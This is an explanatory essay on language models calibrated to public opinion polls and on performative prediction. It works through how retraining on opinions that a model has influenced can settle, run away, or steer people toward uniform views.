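# How language models calibrated to public opinion can change the opinion they are calibrated to

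## What does it mean for a language model to match a population's opinions?

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text, so it can give different answers when asked the same opinion question many times. A model has distributional pluralism if the frequencies of its answers match the views of a chosen group of people. For example, if 60% of the group favours a policy, about 60% of the model's answers favour it. Building such a model creates a feedback loop. A developer fits the model to people's opinions, some of its many users shift towards its answers, and the developer fits the next version to the shifted opinions. How far opinion moves in each cycle is an empirical question, as is whether a society that uses such a model can still revise a prevailing view when the reasons for it weaken.

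A language model matches a population's opinions if it is as likely to give each response to a question as that population is. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on how AI systems might serve people who disagree, calls such a model distributionally pluralistic with respect to that reference population. The agreement between the model's answer frequencies and the population's opinion shares is called calibration.

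Distributional pluralism is easy to confuse with two other properties. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the "Overton window" of publicly acceptable ideas, gives all the reasonable answers to a question. A steerably pluralistic model answers from whichever perspective the user asks for. If someone asks whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre, the Overton-pluralistic model gives the cases for and against, and the steerable one argues for the side the user picks. The distributionally pluralistic model can simply answer yes or no, and if 60% of residents would say yes, it says yes in about 60% of conversations. The match exists only across many conversations, so a single user sees one answer and can't tell that about 40% of users got a different one.

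Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the definition. A calibrated model often repeats a common opinion even when it is harmful. Many open-ended questions have no data on how often people give each answer. Somebody also has to choose which population to match, which for a general assistant is an ethical decision as much as a technical one.

### Comparing answers with a poll

Researchers use opinion polls to measure how closely a model matches a population. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in the American Trends Panel, a survey that Pew Research Center runs in the United States. They gave a model each question with its lettered options, rescaled the probabilities it assigned to the letters so that they summed to one, and compared the result with the weighted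 shares of human respondents. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), a team at the AI developer Anthropic, did much the same across countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, holds 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey.

Suppose the public splits 60/40 on a question and a model answers 90/10. The simplest measure of the mismatch, total variation distance, is half the sum of the gaps between their shares: (|0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4|) / 2 = 0.3. This means 30 of every 100 model answers would have to switch sides to match the public exactly.

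Many survey options have an order, though, and total variation ignores it. If every respondent chose "a great deal", a model that always chose "a fair amount" would be closer than one that always chose "not at all", yet total variation gives both the worst possible score. Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for both how much probability has to move and how many steps along the scale it has to move. They divide by the largest distance the scale allows and subtract the result from 1, so that 1 means a perfect match. With only two options, the scale has one step, so the 60/40 example scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

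Most GlobalOpinionQA results use a third measure, either the Jensen-Shannon divergence or its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance. Both compare each distribution with the average of the two, which is 75/25 when the public splits 60/40 and the model 90/10. The gap between a distribution and that average is the sum over the options of p × log₂(p/m), where p is an option's share in the distribution and m its share in the average. This gap is 0.078 for the public and 0.105 for the model. The divergence is the mean of the two, 0.091, and the distance is 0.30, or 0.25 with natural logarithms. One paper can therefore report 0.09 and another 0.30 for the same mismatch.

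The way a tester extracts the frequencies also matters, sometimes more than the model. In *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, Pavlovic and Poesio (2024) asked OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo to judge whether texts were offensive or abusive, and compared its answers with the split among human annotators. When they asked the model to state the split itself, the total variation distance on texts about Brexit was 0.36. When they drew ten answers per text and counted them, it was 0.12 or 0.13. The test used only 101 texts from each of three datasets, and it covered offensiveness labels, not survey opinions.

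Newer models seem to fail in the opposite way. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites work by Jang and colleagues in which instruction-tuned models describe a target distribution correctly when asked for it, but keep giving the same answer when asked to sample from it. Such a model can state the right share for each opinion and still not be distributionally pluralistic, because the definition concerns the answers it gives, which are also what users read.

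### Training for approval narrows the answers

Developers build an assistant in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing, mostly from the internet. The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data, so if internet users answer a question in several ways, the model should give those answers in about the same proportions. In post-training, developers teach this base model to follow instructions, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. This training objective does not reward the model for giving answers in the same proportions as any group of people.

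Santurkar and colleagues saw the consequence in nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. On most topics the models agreed with the US public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change, and OpenAI's models trained on human feedback matched the public less well than its base models. On alignment with self-described moderates, the base model davinci scored 0.792 and the feedback-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.705. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 0.99 of its probability on one option. Its answers were close to the most common view among liberals and moderates, with minority views left out. For instance, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. AI21's feedback-trained model behaved much like a base model, so the effect depends on how a company does the training.

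The following year Sorensen and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions on GlobalOpinionQA and a personality questionnaire. After post-training, the Jensen-Shannon distance from US respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2, from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma, and only from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3. On the personality questionnaire GPT-3's match improved instead, but OpenAI had by then withdrawn the original models, and nobody outside the company could confirm which base model each assistant was built from. The roadmap presents these results as initial support for a hypothesis, which seems about right.

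When Anthropic's study asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, its feedback-trained model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In the United States 41.2% of respondents choose the economy, and in Russia 83.08% do, so the model's answers are far less varied than those of either population. Yet when Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of feedback training, they were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled most. Which country's opinions a model resembles is separate from how heavily it favors one answer, and feedback training seems to affect the second more reliably.

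Reward training can make common answers more common than they are in the population, an effect called sharpening. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) starts from the standard form of reward training, which maximises reward but penalises the model for straying from its base version. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to its base probability times exp(β × reward), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose the base model matches the public at 60/40, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and the majority's answer gets slightly more reward because slightly more raters hold that view. If β times the reward gap is 1.8, the odds become 1.5 × exp(1.8), about 9 to 1, and the model answers 90/10. Doubling β with the same raters and the same reward gap moves the split to 98/2. Sharpening therefore requires no bias in the raters beyond a majority of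 them holding that view.

Dierking and colleagues also ran a controlled version of the experiment. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards one side of six cultural-value dimensions, such as individualism against collectivism, using questions about everyday decisions with one answer for each side. Under ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all held-out questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. This preference spread to topics absent from training and to free-form answers. With more training, the models also became harder to steer to the opposite side on request, largely because they could no longer identify which answer belonged to it. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the steerability and left the default preference mostly in place. The researchers acknowledge that their training signal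 was deliberately one-sided, unlike that of real post-training.

### Putting the shares back

The simplest fix is to adjust temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities before it picks an answer. In the running example, a temperature of about 5.4 turns 90/10 back into 60/40. But temperature cannot change the order of the options, so it cannot correct a model that ranks the public's least popular answer first. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tried it on a Llama model with a billion parameters. The average Wasserstein distance on OpinionQA fell from 0.22 to 0.17 with one temperature for every question, and to 0.11 with the ideal temperature for each. The 0.11 is the best that temperature could achieve, but it isn't a practical method because finding the ideal temperature for a question requires knowing its poll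 result. Training the model on the survey shares reached 0.13 on questions it had never seen.

Training on survey shares is the main approach of 2025. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) used 3,229 questions from the American Trends Panel to train models to reproduce each demographic group's full distribution of answers, instead of its most popular answer. They estimated the lowest error they could expect by measuring how much two samples of real respondents differ from each other. On OpinionQA, that floor is 0.031, while spreading the answers evenly over the options scores 0.178. Their largest model, Llama-3-70B, scored 0.138 with the best plain prompt and 0.094 after training. Training therefore closed about two-fifths of the gap between prompting and the human floor, but the remaining error is still three times that floor. The improvement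 held up on the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on country-level results in a similar way. Their method beat the alternatives they tried, but they report that even their best models struggle, especially on new questions.

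Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, gathered more than 90 tasks where many answers are acceptable, from individual people's survey responses to random draws. They trained base models on some of the tasks and kept the others for testing. Their results on GlobalOpinionQA show that much of the problem comes from post-training. For Google's gemma-3-12b, the Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.094 in the base model, 0.270 in the instruction-tuned version and 0.077 after Spectrum Tuning. For Qwen3-14B, the figures were 0.088, 0.274 and 0.090. Spectrum Tuning therefore gains little or nothing over the base model on calibration, but it makes the models much more likely to give a valid answer. When asked a survey question without examples, base models put only about half their probability on valid answers, while the tuned models put over 90% there. On tests of general ability,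 the tuned models perform like base models and mostly worse than the instruction-tuned versions.

Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, which is closer to what the developer of an assistant might want. The developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, a second model classifies each answer by the perspective it expresses, and training increases reward while keeping the mix of perspectives close to the specified one. The developer could copy the mix from a poll or make it up.

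All of these need a target distribution, whether for training or for setting the temperature. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, Amazon, September 2026) describes a system that tries to do without one and uses no survey results. Given a question and a country, the system always includes age and gender, and a language model chooses which of education, religion and ethnicity also bear on the question. The system builds every combination of these attributes, estimates each group's size from public statistics, and drops the implausible groups. For each remaining group, a model writes a persona and then several different perspectives that members of the group might hold. The system reads off answer probabilities for every perspective, averages them within the group, and then averages across groups.

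The test data were GlobalOpinionQA, in a version with 2,088 questions and 28,763 pairings of a question with one of 131 countries, and a health-focused subset called VITAL. Across four open models and both sets the method cut the Jensen-Shannon distance by 8.4% to 26.4% against Modular Pluralism, a 2024 method by Feng and colleagues that combines models trained on the writing of different communities. To allow a fair comparison with methods that learn from polls, Wu and colleagues also set aside 57% of the questions as a test. These are the distances there, lower being better:

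| Method | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the country in the prompt | 0.327 | 0.417 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.305 | 0.316 | 0.308 | 0.315 |
| Training on survey shares, after Cao and colleagues | 0.217 | 0.362 | 0.539 | 0.314 |
| Demographic Pluralism | 0.292 | 0.272 | 0.270 | 0.281 |

Training on real survey shares produces both the best and the worst scores in the table. The worst, 0.539, is poorer than the untrained model's, though this may be due more to that training run than to the method. Demographic Pluralism is more consistent and does best on three of the four models, but it is still well short of a match. Its distances, 0.27 to 0.29, are roughly the size of the miss in the worked example, where a model answers 90/10 for a public that is split 60/40. The comparison is inexact because the survey questions often have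 more than two options.

Wu and colleagues also found that most of the benefit on GlobalOpinionQA came from letting members of the same group disagree. When each group had only one perspective, the distance on the countries with respondent-level data rose from 0.211 to 0.314 in a test with Qwen2.5-7B. Weighting every group equally worked slightly better than weighting groups by their real size, which is odd for a method meant to reproduce a population. The larger groups had larger errors, and they do not claim to know why. They also warn that the personas can reproduce stereotypes and that the plausibility filter can remove real minorities.

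### Where calibrated models are in use

No major developer appears to calibrate its public assistant to a poll. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which set out how the companies' assistants should behave, both say that the assistant should describe the main positions on contested political questions fairly and not push a view. This is much closer to Overton pluralism than to distributional pluralism, and neither document names a population whose distribution of opinion the answers should reproduce.

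A model under such policies still has an opinion distribution, but it differs from the public's and tends to concentrate on the hedging option. Santurkar and colleagues found that feedback-trained models, which developers encourage not to take sides, refused only 1% to 2% of multiple-choice questions. When asked in the Anthropic study whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model put 67.3% of its probability on "depends on the situation" and 0.8% on "morally unacceptable", the answer about 31% of Americans give. It put 73.9% on "morally unacceptable" when prompted to answer as a Russian would, although the true Russian share is also about 31%.

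Researchers currently use calibrated models as stand-ins for survey respondents. Suh and colleagues want to use them to try out a questionnaire, decide which groups to over-sample, and test the analysis before surveying real people. They say explicitly that this should not replace human participants. Jo lists simulated economic games, early user studies and marketing interviews as uses, and also imagines a member of the public, a Californian voter, asking a calibrated model how the state is likely to vote on a ballot measure.

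That voter is a problem for every method above, because they all assume that the target distribution does not change. Jo's formal statement of the task has a fixed "ground truth" share for each answer to each question, and only the model's distance from it varies. The training loss in Suh and colleagues also measures distance from a fixed target. Demographic Pluralism does not train on survey shares, but Wu and colleagues score it against past surveys, including some Pew data from as far back as 2002. The assumption is reasonable for a pilot study, since a few researchers looking at simulated answers will not change national opinion. It is less plausible for a model that millions of people consult. If enough Californians read the forecast and some of them vote differently because of it, the share on election day will no longer be the one the developer fitted the model to, and the size of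 the error will depend on how many people asked the model.

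## What happens when a prediction changes what it predicts?

Suppose a polling firm finds that 60% of Californians would vote yes on a ballot measure and publishes that figure a week before the election. Some voters like to back a winner, so the published lead attracts a few more yes votes, and the measure passes with 62.5%. The firm measured opinion correctly, but its forecast was wrong because publishing it moved the vote. Political scientists call this the bandwagon effect. In the opposite case, the underdog effect, voters move towards the side that is behind, and the measure might get 57.5% after the same forecast.

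Predictions can also change what they predict outside politics. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of research on this problem by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), gives two everyday examples. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it and so helps make the prediction true. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to that road and fill it, which makes the prediction false.

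The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, thought this ruled out economic forecasting. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, he argued in *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("economic forecast", 1928) that any forecast published with authority and reach causes economic activity that changes the outcome, and so invalidates itself. He saw this as a basic difference between the social world and the natural one, where a forecast of rain has no effect on the rain.

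Correcting the forecast doesn't obviously help. If the firm knows that publishing 60% produces a result of 62.5%, it can publish 62.5% instead, but the larger lead attracts more voters and the result is 63.1%. Publishing 63.1% produces 63.3%. Each correction moves the vote again, though by less each time.

### Some forecast comes true

Grunberg and Modigliani answered Morgenstern in 1954 with *The Predictability of Social Events*, a paper on prices, and Herbert Simon answered him the same year with a paper on bandwagon and underdog effects in elections. All three concluded that a correct public forecast exists as long as people's reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the published figure never makes the result jump.

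For a single number, the proof needs only school calculus. Let p be the published yes share, R(p) the share the measure then gets, and R(p) − p the gap between them. If the firm publishes 0%, the result can't be lower, so the gap is zero or positive. If it publishes 100%, the result can't be higher, so the gap is zero or negative. If the gap changes continuously with p, it must therefore be zero for some p from 0% to 100%, and there the result equals the forecast.

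In the example, R(p) = 60 + 0.25 × (p − 50), in percentage points, so each point the forecast is above 50% adds a quarter of a point to the yes vote. Solving R(p) = p gives 63.3%, so if the firm publishes 63.3%, then 63.3% vote yes. With an underdog effect of the same strength, 0.25 becomes −0.25 and the forecast that comes true is 58%. L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to forecasts made of several numbers, such as the shares of five parties.

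A correct forecast may exist without anyone being able to find it. Finding it requires knowing the reaction curve, which a firm facing one election can't trace by trial and error. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, says only that a correct prediction exists "conceptually" in most self-defeating cases. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist at all, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data.

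Voters' response to a published figure can also be discontinuous. Suppose some of the measure's supporters stay home when the published figure is 55% or more, because victory looks safe, but vote when it is lower. If the measure gets 52% when they stay home and 58% when they vote, no published figure can be correct. If a firm always published the previous result, its figures would alternate between 52% and 58% forever.

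When voters react strongly to a forecast, more than one forecast can come true. Consider a race that would otherwise be evenly divided, where each point a candidate's forecast is above or below 50% moves their vote 1.5 points in the same direction, up to the limits of 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% would each come true if published. A firm that knew this could decide the election by choosing which of them to publish.

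### From one forecast to a model that is refitted

Machine learning theory long assumed that models can't affect the source of their data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) dropped that assumption in *Performative Prediction*. The term "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance performs an action, as saying "I promise" makes a promise. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain how the idea relates to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. For example, a family might buy books because a model that predicts school success counts the books at home. But a prediction can also change its target without anyone gaming it, as when drivers trying to get home crowd a road that was predicted to be quiet.

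The framework adds one element to the ordinary theory, a distribution map D. For each setting θ of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), D(θ) is the data that the world produces while that model is in use. If people ignore the model, D(θ) is the same for every θ and the ordinary theory applies. For a model calibrated to public opinion, D(θ) would be the opinions people report while they consult that version.

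Retraining means finding the parameters with the lowest average error on D(θ), the data gathered under the current model, and deploying the result. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model, meaning that no other model has lower error on the data gathered under the stable one. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data that would be gathered under that model.

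Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. It has the same mathematics as the ballot measure. The model forecasts a yes vote with probability 0.5 + θ, and people vote yes with probability 0.5 + μ + εθ, where μ is their lean without any forecast and ε is the strength of the model's influence. The error is the squared difference between the forecast and each vote, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A model fitted to opinion before any forecast has θ = μ. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the numbers are:

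| Model | Forecast | Result | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before any forecast | 60% | 62.5% | 0.2350 |
| Stable | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| Optimal | 70% | 65% | 0.2300 |

The stable model's forecast comes true. The optimal model's forecast is five points off, but the model still has the lowest error in predicting individual votes, because its forecast pushes the result further from an even split, which makes each person's vote easier to predict.

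The 1950s economists considered a single published prediction about a whole economy or electorate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a trained model instead makes a separate prediction for each person and influences people through those predictions. A language model is closer to the second case, so any effect it has on public opinion is the sum of the effects of many separate conversations.

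### When retraining settles and when it runs away

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which retraining converges to a single stable model, whatever model it starts from. The condition is ε < γ/β, which involves three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure the movement of the data with the Wasserstein distance, the measure that Santurkar and colleagues used to compare survey answers.
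- γ, the strong convexity of the loss (the error that training minimises), describes how sharply the error rises as the parameters move away from the best ones. If the error is a bowl with the best model at the bottom, γ is the minimum curvature of the bowl.
- β, the smoothness, limits how much the slope of that bowl changes when the data, or the parameters, change by one unit.

The proof combines ε, β and γ. If two developers deploy models one unit apart, their data differ by at most ε. The slopes of their error curves then differ by at most εβ, and because each curve has curvature of at least γ, their lowest points are at most εβ/γ apart. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is below 1, repeated retraining leads to the same stable model from every starting point. With a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance to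 the stable model by a factor of about a thousand.

When a model forecasts a single number and the error is squared, β equals γ and the condition becomes ε < 1, meaning that public opinion must move by less than one point for each point the forecast moves. In the ballot example it moves by a quarter of a point, so the corrected forecasts went from 60% to 62.5%, 63.1% and 63.3% and then barely changed.

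Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can diverge beyond the limit. Suppose the outcome is always 1 + εθ, so that retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. With ε = 0.5 and a start at 0, the model goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and on towards 2. With ε = 1.5, it goes to 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.1 and keeps growing. A stable model still exists at −2, but retraining moves away from it from any other starting point. Vote shares can't grow forever, so in the strong-bandwagon election the forecasts stop at 0% or 100%. A first forecast of 60% leads to 65%, 72.5%, 83.75% and then 100%, while a first forecast of 40% leads to 0%.

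Weak influence alone does not guarantee that retraining settles. A loss that is convex but not strongly convex may have flat stretches or no curvature at all, and Perdomo and colleagues give an example of such a loss where retraining flips between two extremes forever, however small the influence ε is.

When the loss is strongly convex, every stable model also lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the most that the error can change when a data point changes by one unit. If the model has little influence, a developer who keeps retraining ends up close to the best possible model. In the ballot example with ε = 0.01, the stable forecast is 60.1% and the optimal one is 60.2%. As influence grows, the bound becomes too loose to guarantee much.

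Perdomo and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation of a bank that predicts loan defaults, based on 18,357 real credit records. The simulated applicants adjusted three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look like safer borrowers. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants could adjust only a little and failed to converge when they could adjust a lot. The theorem's formal condition held only at ε = 0.01, but retraining also converged at other small values, so the condition seems stricter than necessary. The simulation can't show how real applicants behave, because the researchers chose how the simulated ones would react.

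In *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions*, a blogger who signs as Jessica doubts that a small change to a model always has a small effect on people. Research on people who supervise model predictions suggests that an update can make a model more accurate and still clash with what its users expect. If those users stop trusting the model and decide everything themselves, a small change in its parameters has caused a large change in their behaviour.

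The other assumption is harder to defend for language models, because a neural network's error is not a convex function of its parameters. The theorem is still useful if one describes the model by its answer shares instead of its parameters, as the ballot example does. But this description is simplified, and a proof about answer shares does not guarantee anything about training the network that produces them.

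### Learning and steering

A forecaster whose predictions affect their target can reduce its error in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Suppose a developer considers replacing the current model, φ, with θ. The error after the switch is θ's error on the current data, D(φ), plus the change in θ's error when the data shift from D(φ) to D(θ). Learning reduces the first part by fitting people as they are, and steering reduces the second by changing people so that they are easier to predict.

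In the ballot example, suppose the stable model is in use, with both forecast and result at 63.3%. Switching to a forecast of 70% would raise the error on current voters from 0.2322 to 0.2367, so the switch is worse in terms of learning. But voters would then move to 65%, which would lower the error by 0.0067 to 0.2300, below the stable model's error.

Ordinary retraining does not optimise for such gains, because each round fits only the data at hand. The second way becomes available when a developer compares models by their error after deployment. Some methods for finding the optimal model do this by deploying slightly altered models, recording the error each produces, and moving in the direction that reduced it. A company might give different versions to different groups of users and keep the version that best predicted the later answers of the group using it. It would then be doing much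 the same, and might not realise that it was selecting for influence.

How much steering public opinion can improve a model's score depends on what the score measures. If a developer measures only the distance between the model's answer shares and the public's, the stable model already has a perfect score and steering adds nothing. But language models train on individual pieces of text, and the lowest achievable error in predicting those falls as people agree more and is lowest when everyone holds the same opinion.

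### What later work relaxed

In the original framework, deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. Opinions depend more on their past, and in 2022 Brown, Hod and Kalemaj studied a version in which each round's data are mostly the previous round's, with a fraction α replaced by the reaction to the current model. With α = 0.1, opinion moves a tenth of the remaining way toward that reaction in each round. Retraining still converges in this version, under a suitable sensitivity condition.

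Narang and colleagues (2023) studied several developers who retrain at the same time on data from people who react to all their models. They proved that the models converge if the squares of the developers' ratios εβ/γ sum to less than 1. If every developer had a ratio of 0.4, the condition would hold for at most six developers. Góis and colleagues (2024) let a model's influence on people change over time, because people who receive inaccurate predictions may lose trust in the model.

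All of these results assume that people react smoothly and, for the most part, weakly. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a real example where the reaction isn't smooth. Public schools in Wisconsin predict each student's chance of graduating and offer help to those below a cutoff, so the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff. When there are jumps like this, there may be no stable model, as with the supporters who stay home at 55%. Anagnostides and colleagues showed in 2026 that even when the reaction is smooth, once εβ/γ exceeds 1, finding a stable model belongs to a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

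Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by letting the developer choose at random among all the models deployed so far. Their theorem uses regret, a concept from online learning, where a learner picks a model in each round and then sees the data. Regret is the learner's total error minus the total error of the single model that turns out best in hindsight. In a no-regret algorithm, the regret per round shrinks towards zero, even if an opponent sees each model and then picks data to make it fail. A public that reacts to the model is one such opponent, usually a less hostile one, so the guarantee covers any reaction, smooth or not. If a developer runs a no-regret algorithm for T rounds and then picks one of the T models at random, no fixed model would do better on the data those T models induced by more than the regret divided by T, apart from sampling noise that averages out to zero.

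Suppose the firm forecasting the ballot measure with the stay-at-home supporters publishes the average of all results so far instead of the last result. If it starts at 52%, its next forecasts are 58%, 55%, 54%, 55%, 54.4% and 55%, and they settle around 55%. The results keep jumping between 52% and 58%. No fixed forecast would have done better on those results than 55%, so the mixture of forecasts is stable in the new sense, although each one is wrong by about three points.

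The result is much more general than earlier ones, and the proof is short. Farina and Perdomo extend it to any number of developers, if each runs a no-regret algorithm, and to a public that remembers every past model. But the guarantee covers only the mixture of all deployed models, so it doesn't apply to a developer who always replaces the old model with the newest one. Standard no-regret algorithms also need a convex loss, so large neural networks again fall outside the guarantee.

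Farina and Perdomo present the theorem as a reason why common training methods prevent runaway feedback loops. This is true only in the narrow sense that the developer eventually has no reason to prefer a different fixed model. Opinion can still change a lot. In the strong-bandwagon election, the forecasts that rose from 60% to 100% also ended at a stable model.

### Agreement with a world the model helped to make

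Checking that a model is stable is fairly easy. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, a developer only needs to refit it to the data gathered while it was in use and confirm that the result is the same model. To check that it is optimal, a developer would have to compare it with every other model, each in the world that model would have produced, and no developer has seen those worlds. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, since the data that the model helped to produce never give anyone a reason to doubt it.

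Stability doesn't guarantee a low error. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier work with worst cases where the stable model has the highest error. The strong-bandwagon election is one of them. A forecast of 50% comes true and is stable, but its average squared error is 0.25 per vote, more than for any other forecast. Forecasts of 0% and 100% are also stable, and they are optimal because they have no error. Judged by squared error, a unanimous vote is the best outcome, whether the measure passes or fails.

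A stable model therefore matches the opinions people hold after using it. Its stability is not evidence that those opinions are well founded, or that people would have held them without the model. If the ballot measure is a bad idea and the forecasts helped it win 100% of the vote, the firm's next poll will still match its forecast exactly.

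## Where does repeated retraining on public opinion settle?

Repeated retraining can settle at many different sets of opinions, each with a matching model that further retraining would not change. Where it settles depends partly on whether people return to views they hold for their own reasons or stay where the model moved them, and partly on whether the model reproduces the opinion shares in its training data or exaggerates them.

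### Why training copies the shares

Pre-training minimizes a loss called cross-entropy, which leads a model to match the frequencies in its data. For each piece of text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the words that came next, so a confident wrong prediction raises the loss far more than an uncertain one.

Suppose 60% of the answers in the training data are yes and the model gives yes the probability q. Its average loss is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q), which is 0.693 at q = 0.5, 0.673 at q = 0.6 and 0.778 at q = 0.8. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), so q = 0.6. If the model were scored by its number of correct guesses instead, it would do best by always answering yes. It would then be right 60% of the time, compared with 52% if it answered yes at random 60% of the time.

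Retraining on opinions with cross-entropy loss is distribution matching, meaning that a new model expresses each opinion as often as it appears in the newest data. The match is exact only with unlimited data and perfect training, and only before post-training on human ratings concentrates the model's answers on fewer opinions.

### When people return to their own views

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses this property to work out where repeated retraining leads. He assumes that each round's training data mix two sources. A share 1 − λ comes from a stable distribution S, which no model affects, and a share λ comes from the current model Pₜ. Training copies the mixture, so the next model is:

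Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ) × S + λ × Pₜ

Subtracting S from both sides gives Pₜ₊₁ − S = λ × (Pₜ − S). Each round multiplies the gap between the model and the stable distribution by λ, so after t rounds the gap is λᵗ times its initial size.

In Hardt's paper, λ is the fraction of training text that a model wrote. The same equation can describe public opinion if we assume that the opinion people express is a weighted average of the model's answers and their innate opinion, the one they would express without the model. Then λ is model influence, the weight on the model's answers, and S is innate opinion.

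As an example with invented numbers, suppose the innate yes share is 60%, the first model answers yes 80% of the time, and λ is 0.3. After people have used the model, 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 = 66% of them say yes, and the developer fits the next model to that. The new model's yes rate is closer to the innate share, so the public's yes share falls to 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 66 = 61.8%, then to 60.5%, and soon returns to 60%. With λ = 0.9 it also returns to 60%, but it is still at 67% after ten rounds, which would take a decade if the developer released one version a year.

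When λ is the same in every round, any value below 1 satisfies the weak-influence condition for convergence. Hardt adds how fast the model converges, and a condition on the supply of fresh data when λ varies from round to round. The model converges to S if some round uses only fresh data, or if the sum of the fresh shares 1 − λ over all rounds grows without limit. Fresh shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet the second condition, although they shrink towards zero. With fresh shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the sum never exceeds 1, so about 29% of the initial gap remains and a model that started at 80% settles near 65.8%. With no fresh data, λ is 1 and the model stays at 80%.

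Developers usually keep their old data, which slows the return. Hardt considers a pool that gains r units of fresh data and g units of model output each round and loses none. The gap then shrinks roughly as t^(−r/(r + g)), much more slowly than λ^t. If the pool starts with one round's worth of data at 80% and 70% of each addition is fresh, the model is still at 64.1% after ten rounds. If only 10% is fresh, it is at 76.3% after ten rounds, and each further halving of the gap takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed.

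New data count as "fresh" here only if they follow the stable distribution, so a poll taken this week isn't fresh if its respondents have been asking the model for advice.

### Does opinion have a stable signal?

Hardt uses the term "stable signal" for the part of an outcome that doesn't depend on the deployed model. His main example is again the video site, where watching time depends on a video's quality as well as its prominence. He argues that if clicks depend 90% on display ranking and 10% on item quality, repeated retraining eventually settles on quality. When the model's influence is very strong, this requires penalizing large predictions or rescaling after each round, and the process recovers the ranking of the items but not their exact scores.

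Some opinions probably tend to return after a chatbot shifts them, because they rest on circumstances the chatbot doesn't change. For example, a resident's view of a proposal to charge drivers for entering her city centre may rest on her commute, income and asthma. Her view of a similar charge in a city she has never visited may rest only on what she has read about it. If she read it in a chatbot's answer, there is little to pull her view back.

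The comparison with quality also overstates how reliably experience corrects opinion. A dull video bores each new viewer, so its quality affects the data every time someone watches it, but someone with a mistaken view about trade policy may never run into the consequences. A stable signal in opinion also need not be true or wise. If people hold an old prejudice regardless of what a model tells them, the recursion returns to it as reliably as it would to a well-founded view.

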